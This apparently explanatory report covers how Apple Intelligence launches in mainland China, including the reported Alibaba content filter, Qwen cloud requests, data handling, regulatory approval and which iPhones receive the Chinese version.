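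Apple's launch became the best-known case because of reports, starting with Bloomberg's in February 2025, that the Chinese company Alibaba would censor the iPhone's answers. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* repeats Bloomberg's account that Alibaba would "censor and filter AI output" to satisfy the government, while the models on the device would remain Apple's.

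Later reporting confirms part of this. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that phones sold in mainland China download a local security mechanism that filters content, but does not say who made it. The filter is fairly well established, but its attribution to Alibaba still rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Alibaba's other roles are better documented. With the user's consent, Apple's system can pass harder requests to Alibaba's Qwen models in the cloud. Reuters reported in August that Alibaba had also helped Apple train a model for the Chinese market, citing three people familiar with the matter. 爱范儿 notes that neither company responded to requests for comment.

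Nothing in these accounts suggests that the filter reports users. Apple says its on-device features, such as removing a stranger from a photo, send it no personal data, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026). Requests to Qwen, however, go to servers in China, and users who sign in with a Qwen account can see their history in Alibaba's app.

Apple had not released its AI features to the public in China as of 5 December 2026, although they went live briefly in March, before the regulator had approved them (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*). In the autumn, the industry ministry issued the permits that Apple needed to add Alibaba's models to iPhones (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026). Apple announced a test version for developers from 4 November and a general release in December with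 iOS 27.3. The release does not include the rebuilt assistant that Apple calls Siri AI.

Who gets the Chinese version depends only partly on where the phone is. A phone bought in mainland China always gets it, even abroad. A phone bought elsewhere gets it while in mainland China if its owner's Apple account has a mainland billing address or if nobody has signed in. Two people in Shanghai with identical iPhones bought in Paris could therefore have different models and filters because their Apple accounts have different billing addresses.
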